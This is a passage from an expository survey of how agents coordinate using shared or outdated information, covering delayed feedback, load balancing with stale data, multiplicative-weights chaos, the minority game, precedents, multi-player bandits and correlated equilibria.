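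The quantity that plays the role of the gain is the slope of ρ. Let *s* be the number of percentage points by which ρ falls when usage of the first resource rises by one point near the equilibrium. Solving the equation for small disturbances shows that the group settles whatever the delay if *s* is less than 1. If *s* is greater than 1, it settles only when

τ < arccos(−1/*s*) / (α√(*s*² − 1)).

In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, the resources give equal payoffs when 75% of agents use the first, and σ is 0.25. These numbers give *s* ≈ 3.4, so the delay has to be less than about 0.57 of the average time between an agent's decisions for the equilibrium to be stable. Their agents mostly begin with a delay of 5 such intervals, and the group behaves chaotically.

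Errors make the group steadier because agents with different errors disagree about which resource is better, so fewer of them move together. In the same example, tripling σ to 0.75 brings *s* just below 1, and the group then settles however old its information is, but with about 64% of agents on the first resource instead of 75%. *Beliefs and Cooperation* (1994) reports a similar effect in a model where agents decide whether to cooperate. Long delays and small errors make the equilibrium in that model unstable, and enough uncertainty stabilises it regardless of the delay.

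Hogg and Huberman also proposed letting agents switch to strategies that had earned more. The strategies could differ, for instance, in the age of the information they use. Youssefmir and Huberman gave their agents 100 strategies, with information delays from 5 to 45, and started 99% of the agents on the shortest delay. According to the equations, the group swings chaotically for a while and then settles as the agents spread out over the strategies.

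When they simulated 5,000 individual agents, however, attendance at the resources stayed close to equilibrium for long periods, then swung widely for a while before settling again. This happened because the mix of strategies drifted. Many different mixes can keep the group stable, and while it is stable, old information is as good as new, so agents have no particular reason to prefer one delay to another. The mix changes at random until it can no longer keep the group stable. The swings then return, and strategies that do badly during them lose followers until the group is stable again.

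Youssefmir and Huberman repeated this with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5. When agents switched strategies more often, the bursts were more frequent but shorter. They argue that the bursts differ from the ordinary random variation of a small group, which fades as the number of agents grows. They speculate that the same process could explain why turbulent days cluster in stock and currency markets, but they do not test this on market data.

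### Sending every job to the emptiest server

In a version of the problem from computer networks, each agent is a job that chooses only once. It arrives, joins the queue at one of many servers and leaves when it is done. If the jobs know the current length of every queue, joining the shortest is usually an excellent rule. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher (2000) studied what happens when the jobs know only how long the queues were some time ago.

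Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers, each of which finishes an average of one job a second when busy. Jobs arrive at random, at an average rate of either 50 or 90 a second, and cannot coordinate. A bulletin board lists the length of every queue but changes only every *T* seconds. He compared picking a server at random, joining the shortest listed queue among two or three random servers, and joining the shortest listed queue on the whole board. He measured the average time from a job's arrival to its completion.

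Choosing the shortest queue works best when the board is current, but it does worse than choosing a server at random when the board is even slightly out of date, especially at the higher load. All the jobs that arrive between two updates go to the few servers that looked idle at the last update, while the other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to shoppers rushing to a supermarket checkout that has just been announced as open. He also mentions TranSend, a network service whose designers saw queue lengths oscillate rapidly because the system updated its load information periodically.

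Picking the better of two random servers works well over a wide range of delays. At the higher load, jobs that pick a random server take 10 seconds on average, however old the board is. When every job sees the queues as they were exactly one second earlier, jobs that pick the better of two take 3.2 seconds on average. The average rises to 4.9 seconds with a five-second delay and 6.7 seconds with a ten-second delay. If the information is old enough, a random server becomes the best choice. Mitzenmacher got similar results with only eight servers.

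Mitzenmacher's formulas for the arrival rates suggest why two choices still work well. At the higher load, about ten of the 100 servers are idle on average. Suppose the board shows ten idle servers and every job goes to one of them. Each then receives nine jobs a second but can finish only one. If every job instead compares two random servers, each server that looks idle receives about 1.7 jobs a second. With three choices, it receives about 2.4. When jobs compare two servers, no server can receive more than twice the average rate, however few look idle, because it only receives jobs that happen to look it up. The small sample therefore limits how strongly the jobs as a group respond to the board. This probably also explains why two choices beat three over much of the range, which he found surprising.

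A single job might still gain if it were assigned using the whole board while the others were assigned by comparing only two servers. Mitzenmacher tested this at the higher load by sending some jobs to the shortest queue on the board. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Age of the information | All compare two servers | 1% join the shortest queue: their time | Time for the other 99% | 25% join the shortest queue: their time | Time for the other 75% |
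|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.23 | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 seconds | 4.94 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 seconds | 6.74 | 6.89 | 6.81 | 10.94 | 8.24 |

When information is fresh, jobs that break the two-server rule save time, and the others lose very little. When information is ten seconds old, the jobs that break the rule lose time even if they are only one in a hundred. If they are a quarter of all jobs, they take longer than if they had picked a server at random. So at least in this comparison, self-interested jobs have no reason to break the rule when information is old.

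The swings also depend on all the jobs seeing equally old information. Mitzenmacher ran simulations in which the age varied randomly from job to job, with the same average as before. Every rule that used the board did much better, including joining the shortest queue. Jobs that arrived at almost the same time saw different queue lengths and went to different servers. He found that a wide spread of ages helped more than a narrow one and suggested that it helps when some jobs have very recent information.

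### Learning can make the swings worse

The agents so far have followed fixed rules, apart from those that switched strategies. Agents that learn from experience may also keep causing the swings, even when they use *multiplicative weights*, a widely used learning method.

Each agent keeps a probability for every option. After each round, it multiplies the probability of each option by (1 − ε)<sup>cost</sup> and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Options with high costs lose probability, and the *learning rate* ε determines how quickly. The method is popular because an agent that lowers its learning rate over time does about as well, on average, as if it had always chosen the single option that turned out best.

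*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies what happens when the learning rate stays constant. Its simplest example has two agents, who each choose one of two bins. An agent's loss is ½ if it is alone in its bin and 1 if both agents choose the same bin. Both agents start with the same probability of choosing the first bin, learn the expected loss for each bin after every round, and use a learning rate of 1 − e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.99995.

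From almost every starting point, the agents end up in a two-round cycle, each choosing the first bin with a probability of about 0.145 in one round and 0.855 in the next. They therefore choose the same bin about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that if one bin carries a higher penalty than the other and the learning rate is higher still, the game has cycles of every length, as well as starting points from which the agents never settle into a cycle.

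Few programmers would choose a learning rate so close to 1. But Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, prove that a tiny learning rate has the same effect if the group is large enough. They consider a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, each with a travel cost proportional to its traffic. All the drivers learn the cost of both roads after each round. Let *b* be the fraction of drivers on the first road in equilibrium and *x* the fraction there now. In the next round, the fraction is

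*x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)e<sup>*a*(*x* − *b*)</sup>).

In this formula, the parameter *a* combines the number of drivers, the delay each one adds and the learning rate. Near equilibrium, each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*). The gain is therefore *ab*(1 − *b*), and the limit is 2, as in the simple feedback loop. The game with two bins follows the same formula with *a* = 10 and *b* = ½, so its gain is 2.5.

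If the roads are identical, the drivers settle as long as *a* is at most 8. If each driver adds half a unit to the cost of a road and the learning rate is 1%, *a* passes 8 at about 800 drivers. Larger groups fall into a two-round cycle from almost any starting point, and the swings get larger as the group grows. At *a* = 20, more than 99% of the drivers take one road in one round and switch to the other in the next.

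If the roads differ, increasing the number of drivers eventually leads to chaos. With an equilibrium of 70% on one road, the group stops settling when *a* reaches about 9.5. It first alternates between two values, then repeats a cycle of four, and at larger values of *a* follows no regular pattern. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for any uneven split, a large enough group has Li–Yorke chaos. This means there are infinitely many starting points, and groups that start from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. The definition does not require most starting points to behave this way, and at some group sizes the drivers can still end up in a regular cycle.

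A small change to the method can prevent all this. In another common version of multiplicative weights, an agent multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)<sup>cost</sup>. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that agents using this version settle in every congestion game, even when their constant learning rates differ, provided that 1 − ε × cost is always positive. In the game with two bins, its gain near the even split is ε/(4 − 3ε), which stays below 1 for every permitted learning rate. Agents that start alike still learn only to toss fair coins. The two versions are so similar that earlier work made little distinction between them, which suggests that knowing that agents learn is of very little help in predicting whether a group will settle.

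### Averages that look like equilibrium

For drivers who use the version that can swing, Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average fraction on each road over time converges to the equilibrium fraction, even when the swings are chaotic. This follows from the formula above, in which each round changes the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) by −*a*(*x* − *b*). Since *x* stays at least a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the logarithm stays within fixed limits, and so does the total of these changes. The average change per round therefore goes to zero, so the average of *x* goes to *b*.

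Not every rule has this property. The people who go to the bar whenever last week was uncrowded average 50, not 60.

Drivers' journeys take longer than at equilibrium when *x* varies, even if average traffic is correct. Most drivers are on a road when it is crowded, so their average travel time exceeds the equilibrium time by a fraction equal to the variance of *x* divided by *b*(1 − *b*). For identical roads, this is about 50% at *a* = 10 and 97% at *a* = 20, and it approaches 100%, the worst possible, as the group grows. Each driver would do better by staying on one road while the others kept swinging. Every equilibrium of this game has the lowest possible total travel time, so someone who checked only the equilibria and the average traffic would miss the extra time drivers spend on the road.

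Lowering the learning rate over time reduces the gain, so a group of fixed size can eventually settle. Chotibut and colleagues point out that a large group may swing for a very long time first. If the number of drivers grows as the learning rate falls, the gain can stay above 2, in which case the swings never stop.

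## How does a public record of past outcomes make agents act alike or differently?

The drivers who swung between two roads all drew the same conclusion from the same traffic figures. Agents who interpret a record differently may make different choices, which is why it mattered that Arthur gave his simulated bar-goers different forecasting methods. Physicists have studied this idea in the *minority game*, a simpler version of the bar problem in which they can vary how much the agents' interpretations overlap.

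### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) describes a game in which an odd number *N* of agents choose between two sides each round, without seeing each other's choices. Each agent on the smaller side wins a point. Everyone then learns which side won, but not how many agents chose it. The public history is the sequence of the last *m* winning sides. If the sides are called 0 and 1 and *m* is 3, the history might be 110.

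Each agent responds to the history with a *lookup table*, which lists a side to choose for every possible history. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> histories of length *m*, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible tables, which is 16 for *m* = 2, 256 for *m* = 3 and more than four billion for *m* = 5. Before the game starts, each agent draws a few tables at random, often two, and keeps them throughout the game. After every round, it gives a point to each of its tables that listed the winning side, including those it did not use. It plays the table with the most points, tossing a coin to break ties. This scoring ignores any effect the agent's own choice has on which side is smaller.

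The agents therefore share the public history and the method of learning from it, and differ only in their tables and coin tosses. An agent's own wins and losses don't affect its scores, which depend only on which side won. Two agents that hold the same table always give it the same score if they started it at the same score. One can also think of the tables as private information that a single shared rule takes into account, like the starting locations of Alpern and Reyniers's agents.

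### A round with a two-round history

Johnson, Hart and Hui's *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* represents a table for *m* = 2 as four digits, giving the choices after the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. An agent with the table 0110, for example, chooses side 1 after 01 or 10 and side 0 after 00 or 11.

Suppose five agents start with the history 00, and the winners of the first four rounds are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each of the four histories has come up once, and now 01 has come up again. Side 1 won the round that followed 01 the first time.

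| Agent | Leading table (points) | Other table (points) | Choice after 01 | Points after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111 (2) | 1001 (1) | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | 1100 (3) | 0011 (1) | 1 | 3 and 2 |
| 3 | 1101 (2) | 0000 (1) | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 0110 (3) | 1000 (2) | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 5 | 0010 (2) | 0001 (0) | 0 | 3 and 1 |

Agent 5 wins alone because neither of its tables lists side 1 after 01. The other four agents each hold one table that lists side 1 and one that lists side 0. For all four, the table listing side 1 has the higher score, at least partly because it gained a point when side 1 won the last time the history was 01. So these four agents choose side 1 and lose.

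Every table that listed side 0 then gets a point, which leaves agents 1, 3 and 4 with tied tables. The new history is 10, so the agents look at the third digit. Agents 2 and 3 go to side 0, agent 5 goes to side 1, and agents 1 and 4 toss coins, so the crowd has broken up even though no agent learned how large it was.

### When the tables are the same too

Suppose that 101 agents all hold the same two tables, which list opposite sides for every history. In the first round the tables are tied, so each agent tosses a coin to choose between them, and the group splits fairly evenly. The table that listed the winning side gets a point, so all 101 agents play it in the next round and choose the same side. The empty side counts as the winner, so the other table gets a point, the tables are tied again, and the agents go back to tossing coins. The volatility is 1 in the coin-toss rounds and 101 in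 the others, or 51 on average. If the two tables list the same side for some history, all the agents choose that side whenever that history comes up, even if they toss coins.

Challet and Zhang produced a group like this by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best and resetting the copy's scores to zero. Eventually all the agents held the same tables and could differ only in their scores, which resulted in "tremendous waste". When Challet and Zhang occasionally replaced one of a copy's tables with a new one, attendance became steadier over time.

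Giving everyone more options does not solve this problem if they all get the same ones. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol attendees* cites earlier simulations of the bar in which attendance varied most when every agent could use the whole pool of forecasting methods.

Agents that share one table can still act differently if they differ in how they use it. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) describes a version of the game in which the shared table lists the side that won the last time each history came up. Each agent follows the table with its own probability and otherwise does the opposite. If its score falls too low, it draws a new probability close to the old one. In a simulation of 10,001 agents where a win added as many points as a loss took away, some agents came to follow the table nearly always and others came to do the opposite nearly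 always. When a win added 3% fewer points than a loss took away, the agents' probabilities clustered around one half, which amounts to choosing at random.

### Histories per agent

In the standard game, chance determines how much the agents' tables overlap. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated 101 agents with two tables each and varied the history length *m*. With short histories, the group did much worse than if every agent had tossed a coin. Its volatility was lowest at *m* = 6, where it did better than coin-tossing, and slowly rose towards the coin-tossing level with longer histories.

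Groups of other sizes gave nearly the same curve once Savit and colleagues plotted volatility against

α = 2<sup>*m*</sup>/N,

the number of possible histories per agent. When α is small, volatility is roughly proportional to 1/α, so for a fixed *m* it grows in proportion to the size of the group. It also varies widely from one run to another, depending on which tables the agents happen to draw.

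Theorists have calculated that volatility is lowest at α ≈ 0.3374 when each agent has two tables. Savit and colleagues placed the minimum near 0.5, probably because *m* has to be a whole number, so with 101 agents α jumps from 0.32 at *m* = 5 to 0.63 at *m* = 6.

The example with five agents shows why short histories cause problems. Savit and colleagues explain what happens in a large group when one history, say 01, recurs. The first time, no table has an advantage, so the agents split almost evenly. Suppose side 1 wins by a small margin. Every table that lists side 1 after 01 gets a point. When 01 returns, an agent goes to side 0 only if both of its tables list side 0, which is true of about a quarter of the agents. The other three quarters go to side 1 and lose. Tables that list side 0 get a point, which makes the two kinds of table level again, so the agents split almost evenly the third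 time 01 comes up.

In a group of 1,001, this means that about 750 agents choose the same side every second time a given history comes up. If they tossed coins instead, they would usually be within about 16 of an even split. The group overcorrects, as the drivers did, but separately for each history.

The 75% figure assumes that an agent's tables otherwise have equal scores. In practice, one table may be ahead on points earned after other histories, and then the agent may not follow the latest winner. This happens more often when there are many histories. Hung and Liaw report in *Effective memory of the minority game* that a crowd's contribution to the variance is inversely proportional to the number of histories that have come up an odd number of times so far. Longer histories therefore weaken the crowding.

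### A record with no usable pattern

When α is small, no agent can profit from the crowding. After 01, or any other history of length *m*, each side wins about half the time. Savit and colleagues found that no agent won significantly more than half its rounds. They call this the "efficient market phase" because no information is left that the agents' tables can exploit, even though the group wins few points.

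The record still contains a pattern that agents could use if they looked further back. In a game with *m* = 4, the agents' tables covered only the last four winning sides, but some sequences of five made one side more likely to win next. This may be why agents with larger values of *m* generally won more often when Challet and Zhang simulated a mixed group of 1,001, with values from 1 to 10. The advantage levelled off at around *m* = 6.

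When α is above about 0.34, even the last *m* outcomes alone help predict the next winner. Some agents then win more than half the time, and the group also does better than it would if every agent tossed a coin.

### Crowds and anticrowds

A group can do better than coin-tossers only if its members' choices are negatively correlated. To explain how agents that pursue only their own points manage this, Johnson and colleagues call the agents playing a particular table a *crowd* and those playing its exact opposite an *anticrowd*. Whatever the history, these two groups go to opposite sides, so only the difference in their sizes affects the total. If *n*<sub>R</sub> agents play table R and *n*<sub>R̄</sub> play its opposite, then approximately

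volatility = (1/N) × the sum of (*n*<sub>R</sub> − *n*<sub>R̄</sub>)² over all pairs of opposite tables.

The formula treats different pairs as independent, which is reasonable because a much smaller set of tables can replace the full set. For *m* = 2, one such set is 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110 and their four opposites. Any two of these tables that are not opposites agree on exactly half the histories. In general the small set has 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> tables, and Yeung and Zhang note that using only these has little effect on the volatility.

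If all N agents play one table, the formula gives a volatility of N. If each agent plays a different table and no two of those tables are opposites, it gives 1. If every crowd faces an anticrowd of the same size, it gives 0.

Johnson and colleagues also work out how many agents to expect in each crowd. Suppose 101 agents draw two tables each from the set of eight for *m* = 2. An agent plays the highest-scoring table if either of its draws is that table, which has probability 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%. It plays the lowest-scoring table only if it drew that table twice, which has probability 1/64. So about 24 agents play the best table and only one or two play its opposite, the worst table. Adding up all four pairs gives a volatility of about 8.3. For any small α, the same calculation gives about 1/(3α), if one ignores chance variation in who holds which table.

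*Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* describes how the crowds shrink and the anticrowds grow as *m* increases. At *m* = 5, the small set has 64 tables, and some agents hold two that have both done badly. They have to play one of them, which often puts them opposite a crowd. At *m* = 10, the set has 2,048 tables for 101 agents. Hardly any two agents play the same table or opposite ones, so their choices are almost unrelated.

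This also explains why agents do worse with more tables. An agent with six tables seldom has to play a bad one, so few agents oppose the crowd. Challet and Zhang saw average success fall as they increased the number of tables per agent from two to nine. According to Yeung and Zhang, each extra table raises the best value of α by about 0.5, so agents with four tables do best when α is about 1.34, which requires four times as many histories as agents with two tables need.

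### What the exact solution adds

Counting crowds gives the general shape of the curve. For very large groups with a fixed α, theorists have gone further by using methods that physicists developed for disordered magnets. To calculate their main quantity, the *predictability* H, they score choices as +1 and −1, find the average total after each history, square it, and average the squares over all histories. H is zero if neither side has an advantage after any history.

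The average squared total is the sum of H and the average variance that remains once the history is known. Challet and colleagues explain that agents who learn from their tables' scores end up minimising H. These agents exploit any advantage one side has after a given history, and so remove as much of it as their tables allow. Nothing in this process reduces the remaining variance. If the total after the history 01 alternates between +51 and −51 in a group of 101, it averages zero and adds nothing to H, but the volatility is about 26. In *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, De Martino and Marsili therefore treat zero predictability and small fluctuations as separate requirements for an efficient group.

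The solution shows that α = 0.3374 is a true phase transition, like the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Above it, H is positive, and the group reaches the same long-run state whatever scores the tables start with. Below it, H is zero, and the group can reach many different long-run states depending on the starting scores. There, volatility is lower if agents begin with a strong preference for one of their tables. Yeung and Zhang report that it is also lower if agents respond less sharply to the scores and sometimes play the table with the lower score. Above the transition, responding less sharply does not change the volatility.

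### Does the record have to be true?

All these explanations assume that agents learn something from the past. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), Cavagna tested this assumption by replacing the history with a random string of *m* digits in every round. All the agents saw the same string and looked it up in their tables, but they still scored the tables by which side actually won. With 101 agents, the volatility was the same as with the true record for every *m* he tried, including the *m* at which volatility is lowest and the group does better than coin-tossers.

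Cavagna then gave each agent its own random string. The volatility was the same as for coin tosses, whatever *m* and the number of tables were. This makes sense because agents looking up different entries have no reason to make related choices, even if they hold the same tables. Private strings prevent crowding, but they also prevent the negative correlation that makes a group better than random. Cavagna concluded that agents have to have the same information, whether or not it is true.

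Later work has confirmed this only in part. For agents with two tables each, the comparison now looks like this:

| α | Volatility with the true record, compared with a shared random string |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 | Higher in large groups |
| About 0.2 to 0.34 | No difference found |
| Above 0.34 | Lower |

*Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (Challet and Marsili, 2000) showed that real histories and random strings produce different results when α is above 0.34. In this range, one side is more likely to win after some histories. The history 01, for instance, must be followed by 10 or 11, and if side 1 usually wins after 01, then 11 follows more often than 10. Some real histories therefore occur much more often than others, whereas random strings make all histories equally likely. With real histories, the group behaves as if there were fewer possible histories, which lowers the effective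 value of α and brings the group closer to the minimum.

Challet and Marsili point out that even here, random strings could replace the true sequence of outcomes without changing the results, if each string came up as often as it does in the real game. But nobody can know those frequencies in advance, since they depend on how the agents play.

Researchers took longer to find the difference at small α. In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. Below an α of about 0.2, the true record gave higher volatility than random strings, and the gap widened as the group grew. They think earlier researchers missed this because in groups of 101 the variation between runs was larger than the effect.

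They attribute this to the true record, which keeps bringing the tables back to a tie. When α is small, every history tends to come up exactly twice in 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> rounds, with each side winning once after it. All the tables then have equal scores, and the cycle of even splits and crowds starts again. With random strings, some histories come up several times before others appear at all. The scores drift further apart, so agents are more likely to stick with one table and less likely to move together.

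Hung and Liaw tested this idea by presenting the histories in a fixed rotation, whatever the agents did. When α was small, volatility was highest with the rotation, lower with the true record and lowest with random strings. To measure the difference, they asked how many histories a rotation would need to produce the same crowding as the true record or random strings. In a group of 20,001 agents, a true record with 1,024 possible histories was equivalent to a rotation of about 24, while random strings were equivalent to a rotation of about four, however many histories were possible. This fits the finding of Ho and colleagues that volatility depends only on α with random strings but also rises with group size when the record is true.

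Coolen's *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories* gives a mathematical theory of the game with true histories. It found that the phase transition occurs at the same α as with random strings, and that all histories become equally frequent at the transition. Its predictions for the fraction of agents that never change tables agreed closely with simulations of 8,193 agents. In a comment, Ho and colleagues objected that Coolen had wrongly concluded that true and random histories give the same results below the transition. Coolen replied that he had not claimed this and had solved the equations only above the transition. The evidence for a difference at small α therefore comes from simulations. The evidence for the middle range also comes from simulations, and Ho and colleagues describe the lack of any difference there as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

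A shared random string is enough to produce both the crowding at small α and the coordination near the minimum, and using the true record instead mostly changes the strength of these effects. Cavagna's main idea has therefore held up, although he was wrong to say that the game's features are completely independent of memory.

### Back to the bar

The bar in Santa Fe differs from the minority game in that people know how many came in earlier weeks and the bar holds 60 of the 100. Challet and colleagues remove the first difference by assuming that people care only whether each of the last *m* weeks was crowded. A forecasting method then becomes a lookup table that lists "go" or "stay" for each possible sequence of crowded and uncrowded weeks.

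If a method's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, about 60% of them are at or below capacity, so its table lists "go" for about 60% of histories. Challet and colleagues find that with such tables, the bar problem has the same phase transition as the minority game, at α = 0.3374. For 100 people with two tables each, this corresponds to about 34 histories, so they would do best by looking back about five weeks. They would crowd together if their histories were much shorter, and do no better than if they went at random if their histories were much longer.

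The tables need not match the bar's capacity exactly, but the margin is limited. If they list "go" too often or too rarely, the crowded phase shrinks, and it disappears once the mismatch exceeds

√(ℓ(1 − ℓ)/(π2<sup>*m*</sup>)),

where ℓ is the fraction of people the bar can hold. For the bar with a two-week history, this is about 14 percentage points. A small mismatch can make attendance steadier, because more people then have a lasting preference for one of their tables. Outside the crowded phase, though, average attendance no longer equals capacity.

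Whether the record is true also matters more when the capacity is not half the group. *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs* describes simulations in which average attendance fell into one of two clusters, depending on the run, with very different volatility in each. Random histories did not produce this pattern. Challet and colleagues found that true and random records gave similar results for a bar with a two-week history, but that average attendance could differ markedly with longer histories.

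Their simulations also compared learning with chance in a bar with 60 seats, using different numbers of people. Each person had a two-week history and tables that listed "go" half the time. With about 120 people, half of whom would fill the bar, attendance was further from 60 on average than if everyone had ignored the record and tossed a coin.

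## Can agents use the past to take turns or divide roles without talking?

Agents in the minority game use the past to predict which side will be less crowded. They could also use it to divide roles. If two agents once happened to choose differently, each can treat its own choice on that occasion as its role from then on.

### Turning an accident into a precedent

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players with identical preferences who play the same coordination game repeatedly. At first, they have several equally good ways to coordinate and no way to single one out, so they randomise until they succeed. They then use their successful actions as a *precedent* for coordinating in later rounds.

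Agents that want to differ can also use the past. Suppose two identical agents have to use different slots, A and B. A rule without randomness would always send them to the same slot, so each flips a fair coin every round until they land in different slots. Half of all pairs of flips differ, so this takes two rounds on average. After that, the agents can keep their slots or swap every round, which is fairer if A is better than B. Neither needs a message, because each can work out its next slot from its own last choice.

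The agents must read the precedent the same way. If one keeps its slot and the other swaps, they collide. Two people who reason separately might make this mistake, and Goyal and Janssen examine Haller and Crawford's theory as part of asking how far perfectly rational players can learn to coordinate. Agents with a shared rule avoid such collisions because the rule determines whether they keep or swap. People can also overlook a precedent. In the experiments in *Cognition in Spatial Dispersion Games* (2004), pairs of people with limited awareness of the game's history failed to spread out in a problem that individuals had little trouble with when playing against themselves.

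Some precedents are more useful than others. Haller and Crawford found cases in which players make poor choices early on in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Alpern and Reyniers give an example with two people who want to meet at one of five unlabelled locations and are now at different ones. If each picks at random between the two occupied locations, they meet with probability ½ each round, so meeting takes two rounds on average. They do better if each picks at random among the three empty locations. Their chance of meeting in the first round is then only ⅓. But if they miss each other, one location has been empty both times, and both can go there next, so meeting takes 5/3 rounds on average.

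### Four agents and four slots

In larger groups, some agents can find a slot of their own before the others do. Alpern and Reyniers study a rule under which an agent alone in a slot stays there, and the others draw again from the slots that are empty or hold more than one agent.

With four agents and four slots, each agent has a (¾)³, or 42%, chance of being alone in the first round, so an average of 1.7 agents find a slot of their own. The table compares this rule with one in which everybody draws again until all four have different slots.

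| Round | Agents settled, on average | Chance that all four have separated | Same chance if everyone redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 69% | 26% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 84% | 33% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 92% | 39% |

To find the average time, let T<sub>k</sub> be the expected number of rounds that *k* agents need to fill *k* open slots. Two agents need T<sub>2</sub> = 2. When three agents draw, one is alone with probability 2/3, none is alone with probability 1/9, and otherwise all three are separate. So

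T<sub>3</sub> = 1 + (2/3)T<sub>2</sub> + (1/9)T<sub>3</sub>,

which gives 2.625. With four agents, two are alone with probability 9/16, one with probability 3/16 and none with probability 5/32, so

T<sub>4</sub> = 1 + (9/16)T<sub>2</sub> + (3/16)T<sub>3</sub> + (5/32)T<sub>4</sub>.

This takes about 3.1 rounds, compared with 10.7 if everyone redraws. The gap widens quickly with more agents, because the group loses its partial successes when everyone redraws.

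Alpern and Reyniers prove that no agent gains by breaking the rule, even if each agent cares only about how many others share its slot.

### Which memory does the work

Alpern and Reyniers's agents know which slot they are in, but the public record at the bar contains only total attendance. Suppose exactly 60 people came last week. All 100 people learn the same thing, that the week went well. If their rule uses only the total, they all go with the same probability, and the chance that exactly 60 go again is at most about 8%. If each person also remembers whether they went, the rule "do what you did last week" sends the same 60 people again.

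Private memory also helps the group reach 60 in the first place. After a week with 65 guests, for example, each guest could stay away with probability 5/65 while everyone who stayed home does so again. After a week with 57 guests, each person who stayed home could go with probability 3/43 while the guests return. In both cases, expected attendance the next week is 60. If everyone goes with probability 0.6 in the first week, the group takes about four weeks on average, including the first, to reach exactly 60, and then stays there.

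A public list of the guests' names could replace private memory, because people could look themselves up. It would also let them take turns, for instance in alphabetical order. If they have only the total attendance and their own memories, the same 40 of the 100 people can get stuck at home every week.

### Musical chairs

Agents can divide up slots with even less information. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) studies players who choose among several slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payouts. If two or more players choose the same arm in a round, they collide and get nothing. The players cannot communicate, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only their own reward and whether they collided. They might be radios looking for a free channel.

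Their method, called Musical Chairs, starts with a learning phase in which every player picks arms at random. Each player estimates how good the arms are and uses its collisions to work out how many players there are. With K arms and N players, a player avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)<sup>N−1</sup>. For ten arms and six players, this is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, so a player that collides in about 41% of rounds can infer that it has five rivals.

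Each player then picks at random among the N best arms until it picks one without a collision. It keeps that arm for good, even if other players later pick it too. After the learning phase, a player has to remember only which arm, if any, it is keeping.

Players who see only collisions waste some draws on arms that others already hold. For four agents and four equally good slots, a calculation like the one above gives an average of 5.5 rounds instead of 3.1. Rosenski and colleagues prove that the expected time for a player to settle is at most about 7.4N rounds. In their simulations with six players and ten arms, the players learned for 3,000 rounds, then settled on the six best arms and lost no further reward.

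This takes longer if players cannot tell when they have collided. A reward of zero could then mean a collision or bad luck, while a positive reward shows that the player was alone. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) adapts Musical Chairs to this case by having players draw for a fixed number of rounds. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), this approach requires players to know a lower bound on the quality of the arms they are competing for.

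Musical Chairs gives one player the best arm forever and another the worst of the N. But once every player has a different place, the players can use their places as numbers for taking turns. The survey describes a rotation in which player 1 takes the *k*-th best arm, player 2 takes the next one down, and so on, returning to the best arm after the last one. If *k* goes up by one each round, everyone gets each arm equally often. This requires a common ranking of the arms and at least as many arms as players. When there are too few places, as at the bar, some players have to wait, and the group needs a way to decide whose turn it is.

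### Following a signal

A traffic light solves this problem for two drivers at a crossing. One sees green and goes, the other sees red and waits, and neither would gain by doing something else. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the general idea, now called a *correlated equilibrium*. Before the game, each player receives a signal that doesn't affect the payoffs but may be related to the other players' signals. The players' responses form a correlated equilibrium if no player can do better by changing how it responds to its own signal while the others keep their responses the same. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, since players can ignore their signals.

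The planner's rotation at the bar is a correlated equilibrium, because it sends exactly 60 people each night and nobody gains by disobeying.

Signals can help even more if players do not know what the others have been told. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, retell an example of Aumann's. In a simplified version, two players can each yield or push. If both yield, each gets 6. If one pushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both push, they get nothing. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first player pushes, or only the second does. It tells each player only what that player should do. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will push. Yielding is then worth 4 on average and pushing 3.5, so it yields. Each player gets 5 on average in this correlated equilibrium. Aumann's full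 game has a third option, which neither player uses in the correlated equilibrium, and its best Nash equilibrium gives each player about 4.67.

A mediator like this needs to give different instructions to different players, which a single public announcement does not do.

### Teaching themselves what a signal means

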